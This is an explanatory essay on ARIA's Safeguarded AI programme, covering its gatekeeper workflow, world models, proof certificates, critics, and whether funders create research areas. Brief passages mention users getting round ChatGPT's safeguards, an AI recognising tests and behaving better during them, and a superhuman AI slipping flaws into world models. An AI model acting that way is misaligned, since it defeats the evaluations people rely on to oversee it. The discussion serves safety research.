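# Did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme create a research area?

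## What is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme?

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds research in the United Kingdom. Its purpose in 2024 was to develop AI systems that come with a mathematical proof that they are safe enough for a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid. Since November 2025, ARIA has directed the programme's funding towards a related problem, using AI to prove that software and hardware do what they should. ARIA funds teams in universities, companies and non-profit organisations to do the research. The programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the version of its plan that Nora Ammann published as programme director in May 2026.

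### ARIA and its programme directors

ARIA funds research that has a high chance of failing but would bring large benefits if it worked. Amin and Wichers recount in *Dominic Cummings' "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms* that Cummings, then an adviser to the prime minister Boris Johnson, wanted a British version of DARPA, the agency that develops new technology for the American military. They date ARIA to 2022, when the Act of Parliament behind it was passed, while the technology news site TNW dates it to 2023, when the agency formally came into being. According to TNW's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024), ARIA had £800 million to spend over five years. Safeguarded AI accounts for about 7% of that.

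Amin and Wichers found that ARIA had given more than £50 million to American technology companies and venture capital projects. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, told them she could not see how such awards served the agency's legal duty to benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK.

At ARIA, a programme director starts with a plan for a whole field. The director sets it out in a programme thesis, a public document about what the programme will attempt and why, and then invites teams to bid for parts of the work. Much other public research money goes through grant committees, which don't need a plan for the field. Researchers propose projects, other specialists review them, and a panel funds the highest-ranked applications until the money runs out.

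The first thesis was David Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Dalrymple is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and had worked for years on mathematical approaches to AI safety. After readers commented on his first version, he moved the search for practical applications earlier so that people with real problems could shape the requirements. The director keeps control of projects after the awards. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for two of the later funding calls, offered projects of 27 and 30 months, with a decision after the first 12 months on whether they would continue.

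This way of working affects how to judge ARIA's influence. A director can ask for work that no researcher had thought to propose, but researchers who want the money can also use the director's vocabulary to describe work they were doing anyway.

### The aim in 2024

Dalrymple started from a complaint about how AI companies test their models. The companies ask a model a finite set of questions, or have skilled people try to provoke its worst behaviour. These tests may uncover faults, but he argued that when they don't, the company has learned little about how the model will behave in situations nobody tried. He wanted a guarantee that would hold across an infinite range of plausible starting conditions, with a stated upper limit on the probability of harm.

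He proposed using a "gatekeeper", an arrangement that lets an AI system act only where a person or program has proved it safe. By the end of the programme, he hoped to show a gatekeeper working in at least one narrow domain, where it would beat existing operations on performance and robustness, and where full use would be worth billions of pounds. His candidate domains were electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile telephone networks.

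Besides a good demonstration, Dalrymple wanted the programme to change how governments and companies saw the safe route to powerful AI. He thought they were racing partly because they believed this route would be slow and produce little value. If the programme could persuade them that it would take less than 15 years, and would yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way, then an agreement to follow it might become rational for each of them. This is a very ambitious aim for £59 million, and the argument for it in the thesis relies on a simplified game-theoretic model.

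By May 2026 Ammann had set the diplomatic ambition aside, because AI had advanced faster than expected and an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to build a free, open-source set of tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce proved software, hardware designs and control systems. Proofs about the physical world are still planned, but cybersecurity comes first.

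### Five terms and a narrow bridge

Formal methods is a branch of computer science in which researchers prove mathematically that a system meets a precise description of what it should do. For example, an AI system might control the traffic lights at each end of a bridge too narrow for two cars to pass, setting them according to the queues. An engineer could test the system by watching the bridge for a month. If no cars met head-on, she would know that the lights worked for that month's traffic. A proof that cars never meet head-on would cover every order in which they could arrive.

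To prove anything about the bridge, she first has to write down how the bridge and its traffic behave. This is the world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts. She might write that the bridge is 100 metres long, that drivers stop at red, and that no vehicle crosses at less than 5 metres a second. It follows that every vehicle is off the bridge within 20 seconds.

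She also has to state exactly what counts as safe. Her safety specification might be that vehicles from opposite ends are never on the bridge together. Real specifications often limit the probability of a danger instead, because few dangers can be ruled out entirely. She might require that the chance of a head-on meeting stay below one in a million for each vehicle that crosses.

A verifier is a program that checks whether the system meets the safety specification within the world model. In the bridge example, it checks whether the lights could ever let two vehicles meet, given what the engineer wrote down about speeds and drivers.

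If the answer is no, there has to be a reason, and a proof certificate is a record of that reason which a small, trusted program can check. For the bridge one sentence will do: whenever one end shows green, the other end has shown red for at least 30 seconds. Finding such a sentence can take ingenuity. Checking it takes much less:

- It holds at the start, because both lights begin at red.
- It goes on holding, because the controller turns a light green only after the other has been red for 30 seconds, and keeps that other light red in the meantime.
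- It prevents a meeting, because the last vehicle from the far end went in at least 30 seconds ago and needed at most 20 to cross.

The check is the same whether the sentence came from a professor or from an AI system that nobody trusts. Much of the programme's appeal is that AI does the hard search while people rely only on the small checker. A controller made from a neural network is far harder to reason about than a rule with a 30-second wait, and Ammann concedes that a conventional proof that such a network keeps a power grid stable may not be achievable.

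A proof is also only as good as its world model. A tired cyclist who rides at 3 metres a second needs 33 seconds to cross. If he sets off just before his light turns red, he may meet a van coming the other way, even though every line of the proof is correct. The engineer's mistake was to leave him out of the model. She could include him by assuming, for example, that at most one vehicle in ten million takes longer than 30 seconds, which would be enough to prove the one-in-a-million limit but not the absolute rule. Because the proofs depend so heavily on such assumptions, Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit the models.

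Proofs about software are often easier because they may need few or no assumptions about the physical world. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter from ARIA about its cybersecurity plans, gives the example of a proof that unzipping a compressed file always returns the original data. The programme's best-known precedent, DARPA's HACMS programme, also dealt with software. It funded formally verified software components that withstood sustained attack by hired hackers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Dalrymple compared his plan to HACMS when he spoke to TNW in April 2024. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was to become ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *The Great Security Update*.

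### The strands

ARIA divided the programme into strands, several of which correspond to parts of the bridge example. In the theory strand, mathematicians and computer scientists devise languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 funded projects in this strand. Teams in the infrastructure strand turn the languages into software that stores the models and checks the proofs. The interaction strand is for tools that help people write and review models and specifications, with AI assistants doing part of the work. In the sociotechnical strand, researchers from economics, law and the social and political sciences study who should decide how much risk is acceptable and how to keep the technology under public control.

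The machine-learning strand was to give one non-profit organisation £18 million to train AI systems to build models and find proofs, but ARIA cancelled the strand and moved the money to the tools. The applications strand took the gatekeeper idea to industries that might use it. One of its teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. In the cybersecurity strand, "blue teams" build security-critical components with machine-checked proofs and a "red team" tries to break them, in eight-week cycles. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page has a rolling call for more blue teams.

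ARIA also numbers its strands, but what a number refers to can change. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning in the 2024 thesis and has meant applications, including cybersecurity, since May 2026.

### Timeline

- February 2024: Dalrymple publishes the first programme thesis.
- April 2024: ARIA announces the £59 million and opens its first call for proposals, for the theory strand.
- Mid-2024: the programme gets under way.
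- April 2025: nine teams are at work or about to start in the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).
- November 2025: ARIA cancels the machine-learning strand.
- Early 2026: Dalrymple becomes technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before it began, succeeds him as director.
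- May 2026: Ammann publishes the second programme thesis.
- 18 May to 1 July 2026: ARIA takes bids for cybersecurity projects, on the dates in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026).
- Between July and mid-October 2026: ARIA announces eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million; they were on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page by 15 October.
- End of 2027: the programme is due to finish.

### What the programme has to answer for

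ARIA requires every programme to have a goal that is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". Dalrymple made this case in 2024 by arguing that very little research anywhere aimed at quantitative safety guarantees, since most people thought them impossible or impractical. In 2026, Ammann wrote of "decades of progress to build on" in databases, in software for checking proofs and in category theory, an abstract mathematics of how parts combine. She described the programme as a bet on joining these together for AI agents to use.

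Both may be right, because a new field can combine existing work in a new way. But starting a field is different from bringing existing specialists together under a new title, even if the list of projects looks the same. The first question is therefore whether Safeguarded AI created a research area or enlarged and renamed an existing one. The second is whom it drew in, and whether they changed what they work on. The third, and the hardest to observe, is what would exist today without ARIA's funding.

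## How are a world model and a verifier meant to make an AI system safe?

One engineer could describe the traffic on the narrow bridge, state the rule and check the proof herself, but nobody could do that alone for an electricity grid controlled by a neural network. Dalrymple's plan in 2024 was for AI to do most of the writing and nearly all of the proving, while people made the decisions that a proof can't settle.

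### The gatekeeper workflow

The workflow in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis starts from a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available. Engineers make several copies of it and train each copy for a different task. The work then goes in this order:

1. Groups of people discuss the risks and benefits of the planned system with one copy, which turns their conclusions into proposed text for the safety specification.
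2. Other copies question scientists, read research papers and analyse data, and they propose additions to the world model. Human reviewers look at every proposed change to the model or the specification before accepting it.
3. Another copy learns to do the job itself, such as balancing the grid. Engineers train it to perform well and also to be easy to prove things about. Meanwhile, an AI system searches for a certificate which shows that this controller meets the specification within the world model.
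4. A small checking program, which its makers have formally verified, accepts or rejects the certificate.
5. Operators deploy the controller only if the checker accepts.

After a rejection, the checking software should return an error message or a counterexample, which is a situation where the specification fails. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple suggested adding counterexamples to the controller's training data. He also suggested using the verifier during training, so that the controller never tries an action the verifier would reject.

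Dalrymple wanted to limit the copies that help with the world model and the specification to roughly human ability, while the controller and the proof search could go far beyond it. People have to read a world model and judge it, and an AI system much cleverer than they are might put something in it that they would miss. A certificate doesn't need the same caution, because people rely only on the checker.

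### What the guarantee adds to testing

The checker has to confirm that, for every starting condition in a set, the probability that the system does something unsafe is at most p. People choose both the set and p. For the grid, the set might contain every level of demand between two limits, with any one power line out of service. A proof covers all of these conditions, as the 30-second rule at the bridge covered every order of arrival, but it covers nothing outside the set.

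Testing, by contrast, gives statistical evidence. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, an engineer needs about 30,000 runs without a failure, and that result holds only for conditions like the ones she sampled. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. Once other drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the million miles would no longer be good evidence that the car is safe.

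Sampling works even less well when somebody is looking for weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through several months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Dalrymple and colleagues still want companies to keep testing, because tests are cheap and nobody knows when stronger guarantees will be ready.

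### A specification of harm

Dalrymple gave an example of what a safety specification for an AI controller might look like. In words, it is:

*P(somebody comes to harm with the AI in control who would have been unharmed had it done nothing) < 0.0001*

Suppose the world model runs twice with the same weather, equipment faults and luck. In the first run the AI is in control, and in the second it does nothing. The pair counts against the AI if at least one person harmed in the first run is unharmed in the second. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 pairs may count against the AI.

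The comparison avoids blaming the AI for accidents it had no part in, but it counts a pair of runs only once whether the AI harms one person or a thousand. "Doing nothing" is also an awkward baseline for a grid, which would soon fail without a controller. Suppose the AI cuts the power to a hospital and a patient dies. The formula doesn't count her death if she would also have died in the blackout caused by doing nothing. The grid's existing controller would be a better baseline.

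Dalrymple meant the formula only as an illustration, and his later revision pointed readers to research on measuring the amount of harm. But a better formula would leave the same difficulty, because the checker doesn't test whether the specification expresses what people care about. People have to work that out before the proof begins.

### The framework and its grades

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues generalise this arrangement. They define a guaranteed safe system as one whose safety guarantee comes from a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model has to include every future effect that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than will occur. The specification has to express how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee.

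They grade each component according to how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest grade | A grade in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: no model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and probability that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
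| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a calculation that would cover every case if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The grades don't reflect difficulty. For instance, nobody knows how to write a grade 7 specification. At the top of the world-model scale, having no model is a strength, because the proof then doesn't depend on any assumptions about the environment. The proof about unzipping a file comes close.

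On the verifier scale, most ordinary testing falls in grades 1 to 4, and Dalrymple and colleagues ask for at least grade 8 where people need a strong guarantee. At grade 8, the engineer can stop the calculation at any time and know how much it has not covered. At grade 9, the true probability of failure within the world model is no higher than the verifier's figure. They regard grade 9 as enough for a formal proof, even if the proof is far too long to read, because a person can write a checker for it in a few hundred lines of code.

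Dalrymple's later revision of the thesis aimed for world models of grades 2 to 4 and safety guarantees of grades 7 to 9. At grade 7, the verifier produces an estimate that would become correct with unlimited computation. At any given moment the estimate may be too low by an unknown amount, so the word "guarantee" somewhat overstates what this grade provides. He was unsure whether AI could find enough full proofs, so he also considered a looser certificate, a log of a calculation that uses random sampling. The checker would confirm that the random numbers came from a verifiable source and that the calculation followed its rules.

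How strong a safety guarantee a system can have depends on its job. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that translates programs from one programming language to another. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain security holes, and the world model describes little more than the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. For a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, the world model would have to include what people do with the advice. People also sometimes disagree about whether somebody has been harmed. An engineer could replace "harm" with something easier to measure, but an AI system that pursues this substitute hard enough may satisfy it and still cause harm.

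### A certificate worked through

An invented example shows how a certificate can prove that a probability is below a limit. An AI system assigns repair crews on an electricity network. At each step, the backlog of jobs rises by 1 with probability 1/4 and falls by 1 with probability 3/4. The run ends when the backlog reaches 0, which is safe, or 10, which is unsafe. The specification requires the probability of reaching 10 to be below 0.0001.

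The AI system that searches for proofs offers this function as a certificate, where x is the size of the backlog:

*V(x) = 3^(x − 10)*

V is a kind of danger score. It is 1 when ten jobs are waiting, 1/3 when nine are waiting, 1/9 when eight are, and so on down. The checker has to confirm a few facts about it:

- V is never negative, and it equals 1 at the unsafe backlog of 10.
- The expected value of V stays the same at each step. If the backlog rises, V triples, and if it falls, V drops to a third. The average is therefore (1/4 × 3V) + (3/4 × V/3) = V.
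- V is below 0.0001 at the starting backlog.

Since the expected score never changes, the average score at the end of very many runs must equal the starting score, V(x). Every run that reaches 10 ends with a score of 1, and every other run ends with a small positive score. If the chance of reaching 10 were greater than V(x), the runs that reached it would alone push the average above V(x), which is impossible. So the chance of reaching 10 from a backlog of x is at most V(x).

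From a backlog of 1 the limit is 3^(−9), or about 0.00005, and the checker accepts. From 2 it is about 0.00015, and the checker rejects. The gatekeeper would therefore let the system start work with one job waiting but not with two. This example is small enough to calculate the exact risks, which are about 0.00003 from 1 and 0.00014 from 2. The certificate overstates both a little, but the checker would reject a backlog of 2 even with a better certificate. In larger problems a rejection may only mean that the AI hasn't found a good enough certificate.

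V was also easy to find, by guessing that each extra job multiplies the score by some number a. The average score then stays constant if a/4 + 3/(4a) = 1, so a is 1 or 3. If a is 1, the score is always 1, which is valid but useless, so a is 3.

A real grid has many continuously changing quantities and a neural network in control, so solving such an equation would be impractical. Ammann proposes training another neural network to serve as V. The checker would then have to confirm the facts for whole ranges of states at a time. Dalrymple envisaged dividing the possibilities into finitely many regions and proving a limit for each. Mathematicians call a quantity like V a supermartingale if its expected value never rises, and both theses list a type of supermartingale among the certificates the programme's language should be able to express.

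### When the world model is wrong

The probability of 1/4 describes the AI system and its surroundings together, because it depends on how well the AI assigns the crews, how often equipment breaks and how long a repair takes. More generally, ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a certificate as an argument about a controller combined with a world model.

Suppose that equipment breaks more often than the engineers assumed, as it might in a bad winter, and the backlog rises with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4. The chance of getting from 1 to 10 is then 1/1,023, or about 0.001. This is about 19 times the limit that the checker certified and nearly 10 times what the specification allows.

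A proof is therefore only as good as its world model and its specification. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses this to argue against the whole approach. Dickson's example is the software that helped to land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that bugs would not make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the physical landing or about what would happen if a transistor in the computer was defective. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

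For the most serious threats, he doubts that anybody could write the world model. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect a person requires simulating the virus and the body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which has two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and the simulation would also need detailed measurements of the body's initial state. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he compares what such proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

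Some of the proposals need less modelling than Dickson assumes. A manufacturer could prove that its DNA synthesiser refuses to make the pathogens on a list without simulating the human body, and a commenter on the post objected that Dickson had ignored such narrow aims. But *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* also gives an example in which an AI system limits the risk of harmful use for any given sequence. That requires a model of how molecules cause disease, so Dickson's argument fully applies to it.

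The specification can be the harder part even when the whole environment is software. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers don't have to prove things about every possible system, because they can design new systems to be easy to verify. Another commenter accepted this for a program's own behaviour, and could imagine proving, for example, that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. But he asked how anybody would specify that the program won't trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. To rule that out, the specification would need to describe every way the rest of the world can go wrong.

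A user may also be unable to confirm that the machine she is using is the one the proof describes. Dickson argues that the user would need to inspect the machine's circuits for defects and hidden changes, and that she couldn't check a chatbot on a remote server at all. Ammann lists this as an open problem in her 2026 thesis.

### Conservative models, monitors and backups

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to a hidden one, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will notice the missing cyclist. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to predict the world accurately enough to stop the system. This argument seems weaker, because an AI system could do great damage by crude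 means, and its own predictions might come from a network that no auditor can read.

Their practical replies are more convincing. One is to make the world model conservative, so that it includes more possibilities than will occur. In the repair example, the engineers might admit that they don't know how often the backlog rises and assume only that the probability is never above 1/3, without saying how likely each value is. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds. The proof then has to hold for every value up to 1/3, even if the value changes at each step in the worst possible way.

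The old certificate no longer works under this assumption, because V could rise on average. A new one, 2^(x − 10), works, but its limit for a starting backlog of 1 is about 0.002, so the checker rejects the system. Including their doubt in the model has kept the engineers from a false assurance. To pass the check, they would have to change the system itself, for example so that the network could safely carry 14 waiting jobs and only the fifteenth was dangerous. The limit would then fall to about 0.00006.

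A conservative estimate of the risk rises as the engineers become less certain. If they could say only that the probability is never above 1/2, the chance of reaching 10 from a backlog of 1 might be as high as 1 in 10. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend modelling people in this way, as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. The set has to be wide enough to include what people actually do. If it's so wide that people might do anything, hardly any useful system will pass.

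The paper also shows how to allow for doubt about the model as a whole. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, that probability is about 0.9999 after 100 steps. This uses up the entire allowance of 0.0001, before counting any risk that the model itself includes. The formula also needs a trustworthy value for ε, which may be as hard to find as the right model.

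Another reply is to keep checking the world model after deployment with a run-time monitor, a program that compares what happens with what the model allows. The monitor would need roughly 100 steps to tell a probability of 1/4 from one of 1/3 with much confidence. A run that starts with one job usually lasts only a few steps, so the monitor would have to collect records from many runs. Observation works better than proof here, since about 1 in every 1,000 real runs would end in failure and the engineers would eventually notice.

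A monitor can act sooner if it watches for danger directly and has a backup controller to call on. Suppose a simple backup rule takes over when the backlog reaches 5 and calls in extra crews. With those crews, the probability of a further rise falls to 1/5. Even if that probability is 1/3 in ordinary operation, the chance that the backlog grows from 1 to 10 is about 0.00003, which meets the specification. The backup also depends on assumptions, above all that the extra crews turn up, but these may be easier to check than a full model of the network.

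Dalrymple and colleagues want such a backup because many systems can't safely be switched off at once. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, needs something to bring it safely to a stop. They also suggest proving safety for a limited period, after which the system must be proved safe again or go into a safe mode. Dalrymple's later revision called for a backup controller that performs less well but is provably safe in a wider range of situations. Ammann kept the arrangement in 2026, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup whose combined behaviour has a certificate. She accepts that as AI takes over the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit.

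Dalrymple also tried to choose problems where a good world model was possible. In his later revision, he asked for applications that scientists already understand in principle and that don't depend too sensitively on their initial conditions. Repair backlogs and supply chains might qualify. He listed weather prediction there as a possible application, although weather is the standard example of a system in which small initial differences grow large. The objection is much less damaging to proofs about software and narrow control problems than to the broader hope of proving that a general-purpose AI system will do no harm.

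### Four parts

The gatekeeper combines several ideas, and some could be new even if others were old. Dalrymple and colleagues make no claim to have invented the division into a world model, a specification and a verifier, which they trace back to a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961. It helps to judge these four parts separately:

- AI-found proofs. An AI system does the searching and a small program checks the result. The proof might be about a piece of software, a theorem in pure mathematics or a backlog of repairs.
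- Certificates for learned controllers. These are functions like V that limit the risk from a system with a neural network in control, and the function may be a neural network too.
- A common language for world models. Engineers describe power flows, epidemics and computer programs in different kinds of mathematics, and a shared language would let them join the models together. In Dalrymple's example, a lockdown in the model of an epidemic changes the demand for electricity in the model of the grid.
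- The integrated workflow. This takes a project from public discussion of the risks, through the writing of the model and the search for a proof, to a controller that operators deploy only if the checker accepts it.

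## How can one tell whether a funder created a research area?

The four parts of the gatekeeper are ideas, and an idea can circulate for decades without anybody making a career of it. It becomes a research area when enough people work on it together for a newcomer to be able to join them. An outsider can look for five marks of this:

- People share a question and roughly agree on what would count as an answer.
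- Outsiders use a name for the work, for example in a job advertisement or the title of a course.
- The people who do the work cite one another, including colleagues they disagree with.
- They hold a workshop or conference that has happened more than once.
- The money comes from more than one source.

Young areas seldom have all five marks, so this is a matter of degree. Some marks are also easier for a funder to create. If a funder pays for a yearly workshop and requires its teams to attend, the area will soon have recurring meetings, and the teams will probably cite each other. The funder can't so easily get a university abroad to advertise a post in the subject, or persuade another funder to support the research. Outsiders' use of the area's name and funding from other sources are therefore better evidence that an area exists than meetings or citations among the funder's own teams.

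### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a funder offers £10 million for proofs about traffic on narrow bridges. The money might do any of the following:

- Originate the idea. Nobody has tried to prove such things before, and the funder's director thinks of it and pays people to start.
- Assemble scattered work. A traffic engineer in Leeds and a probability theorist in Lyon have each solved part of the problem without having heard of each other, and the funder puts them on one team.
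- Enlarge the work. A group of five people already writes such proofs, and it now employs fifteen.
- Prompt relabelling. A specialist in queues puts "bridge safety" in the title of her next application and goes on proving the same theorems as before.

A big programme probably has several of these effects at once. If the funder originated the idea and people took it up, the funder created the area. If it assembled scattered work, it has a good claim to have created the area, unless the engineer and the theorist would soon have met anyway. Tripling the size of an existing group doesn't create an area, though it may be a better use of money than either. Relabelling existing work adds no research, at least at first.

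### ARIA's standard and the missing comparison

Ammann lists three conditions that an ARIA programme's goal must meet. It must be "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention", change what people think is possible or valuable, and have the potential for very large social and economic returns. All three concern a scientific or technical capability rather than a research area. ARIA could reach its goal by paying an existing field to work faster, or it could start an active new field that never reaches the goal.

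The rule is also a forecast, because ARIA has to apply it before spending the money. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24*, the chief executive says the agency chose areas where breakthroughs are currently unlikely because the ideas are too speculative, too hard or too interdisciplinary. There should be little earlier work on an idea that other funders found too speculative, but there may be plenty on one they found too interdisciplinary, spread across departments that ignore each other. ARIA's contribution would then be to bring those departments together.

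To tell whether the forecast was right, one would need to know the programme's additionality, which is the difference between what happened with the grants and what would have happened without them. Dalrymple's example of a safety specification relied on a similar comparison between two runs of a world model, but no one can observe how 2024 would have gone without ARIA.

One way to tell is to follow the applicants who nearly won. They resemble the winners, and if they do the proposed work anyway with somebody else's money, the grants made little difference. But this requires the funder's records of who lost. Without them, one can compare the winners' papers from before and after the grant, although researchers also change topics for other reasons, and AI research as a whole has changed quickly since 2024. One can also check whether other funders were paying for similar work, or ask the researchers,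 who know their own plans best but have an interest in telling a funder that its money was decisive.

### Can money move scientists?

Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, had the records that most outsiders lack. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists can propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also publishes requests for applications, each of which sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill gaps in what the agency funds, so the requests serve a similar purpose to an ARIA call.

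Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier papers resembled each request. The method scores two texts as similar when they share topics, and rare topics count for more. Of the 20.2 million scientist-request pairs, about 1 in 1,800 led to an application. He could then compare how strongly scientists responded to more money and to a more familiar topic.

Scientists' familiarity with a topic mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that having earlier work in the closest 1% to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that scientists would want a fourfold increase in funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their earlier work.

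One standard deviation is a fairly small step. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. An average next project for her would be a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. A trial of a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be one standard deviation closer to her old work. He estimates that she would be equally happy with the dengue trial or with the DNA vaccine project at four times the funding. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary for general readers, Myers (2019) estimated that a 30% change of topic costs roughly $4 million, which is much more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

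He estimated this trade-off from who applied for which grants. To find out what the grants did, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. He also found that the scientists who applied for targeted grants were more productive, which might more than offset the grants' extra cost.

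If researchers in mathematics and computer science behave the same way, most of those who answer a funding call will already have been working on related topics. Changing field may be somewhat easier for them than for biomedical researchers, because a theorist has no laboratory to refit, and a single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000. But a theorist who changes field gives up years of specialised knowledge, the other main barrier that Myers considered.

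Because his measure compares texts, a scientist who relabels the same experiments in the funder's vocabulary will seem to have moved towards the funder's topic. Interviews can help detect this. The sociologist Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities who had come to depend on outside money as university budgets shrank. *The Art of Getting Funded* (Laudel, 2006) reports that they developed strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research, and that these strategies differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest. The adaptation affected the research itself, including its quality and how innovative it was.

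*Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) lists several ways researchers respond to funders besides adapting the content of their research. They may try to change the funding environment, find new ways of getting money or find new ways of using it. A physicist who wins a grant in an unfamiliar programme may therefore have learned how to apply and changed little else.

Other studies also describe pressure to fit research to the available funding. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares two groups of biomedical researchers at a Danish public university, one in centres with private sponsors and the other in an ordinary department that had lost out as the funding system changed. It reports that scientists felt considerable pressure to adapt their research as money concentrated on fewer specialties. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) cites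 evidence that researchers who have to compete for grants fit their agendas to funding programmes and avoid risky projects.

This may be compatible with Myers's finding that it is expensive to get scientists to change topics. A physicist can choose a different material, stress a different application and rewrite the introduction without going further than the small steps Myers measured. Scientists can also feel a lot of pressure without changing much. Together, the studies suggest that researchers may change how they describe their work more easily than they change the work. To tell whether a grant changed somebody's topic, one has to compare methods and results, because titles and abstracts can change even when the work doesn't.

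### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Historians have disagreed about how far a single funder, the Rockefeller Foundation, was responsible for molecular biology, the study of life at the level of molecules such as proteins and DNA. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field of science". *Biopower*, a chapter in a book on science and social activism, is much less friendly to the foundation but agrees that its influence was large. It closely connects the rise of molecular biology with the foundation's programme, which it says aimed at social control.

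Robert Kohler's 1976 history, *The Management of Science*, explains how the Rockefeller Foundation became able to steer a science. In the 1920s its trustees feared being accused of dictating the course of research, so the Rockefeller boards mostly gave money to whole institutions, for buildings and endowments, and let them decide how to use it. One board granted $16 million for the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929, less than 2% of which went directly to research. By the middle of the decade, American universities had grown too big for the foundation to influence them all in this way, and it could stay important only by narrowing its focus. After a reorganisation in 1928 it turned to research grants, and its own officers began to decide which research to fund.

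The Rockefeller Foundation's choice of biology depended a good deal on who happened to be in charge. An earlier programme in human biology ended when the foundation was reorganised. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who agreed to direct the natural sciences in 1930, wanted to develop the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned the next year. His successor was Warren Weaver, a physicist who believed the long-range future of physical science lay in its application to biology.

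Weaver drew up an elaborate plan, worked out specific lines of research from it, and looked for competent scientists to carry them out. Much of his support went to biologists using new physical and chemical techniques, such as isotopes, ultracentrifuges and X-ray crystallography. Kohler calls him a "manager of science" and sees him as a forerunner of the directors of the big government funders, although those directors had less discretion because other scientists reviewed the proposals. An ARIA programme director has a job much like Weaver's.

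Weaver's programme at the foundation ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. In 1938, five years after the programme began, he coined the term "molecular biology" for work that the foundation was already supporting, and scientists quickly took it up.

The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard account in 1982. She accepted that the foundation had sped up the spread of molecular approaches through the life sciences, but denied that it had directly helped to build molecular biology's identity as a discipline. On this view, Weaver helped existing sciences acquire new tools, and something else must explain how the new discipline arose.

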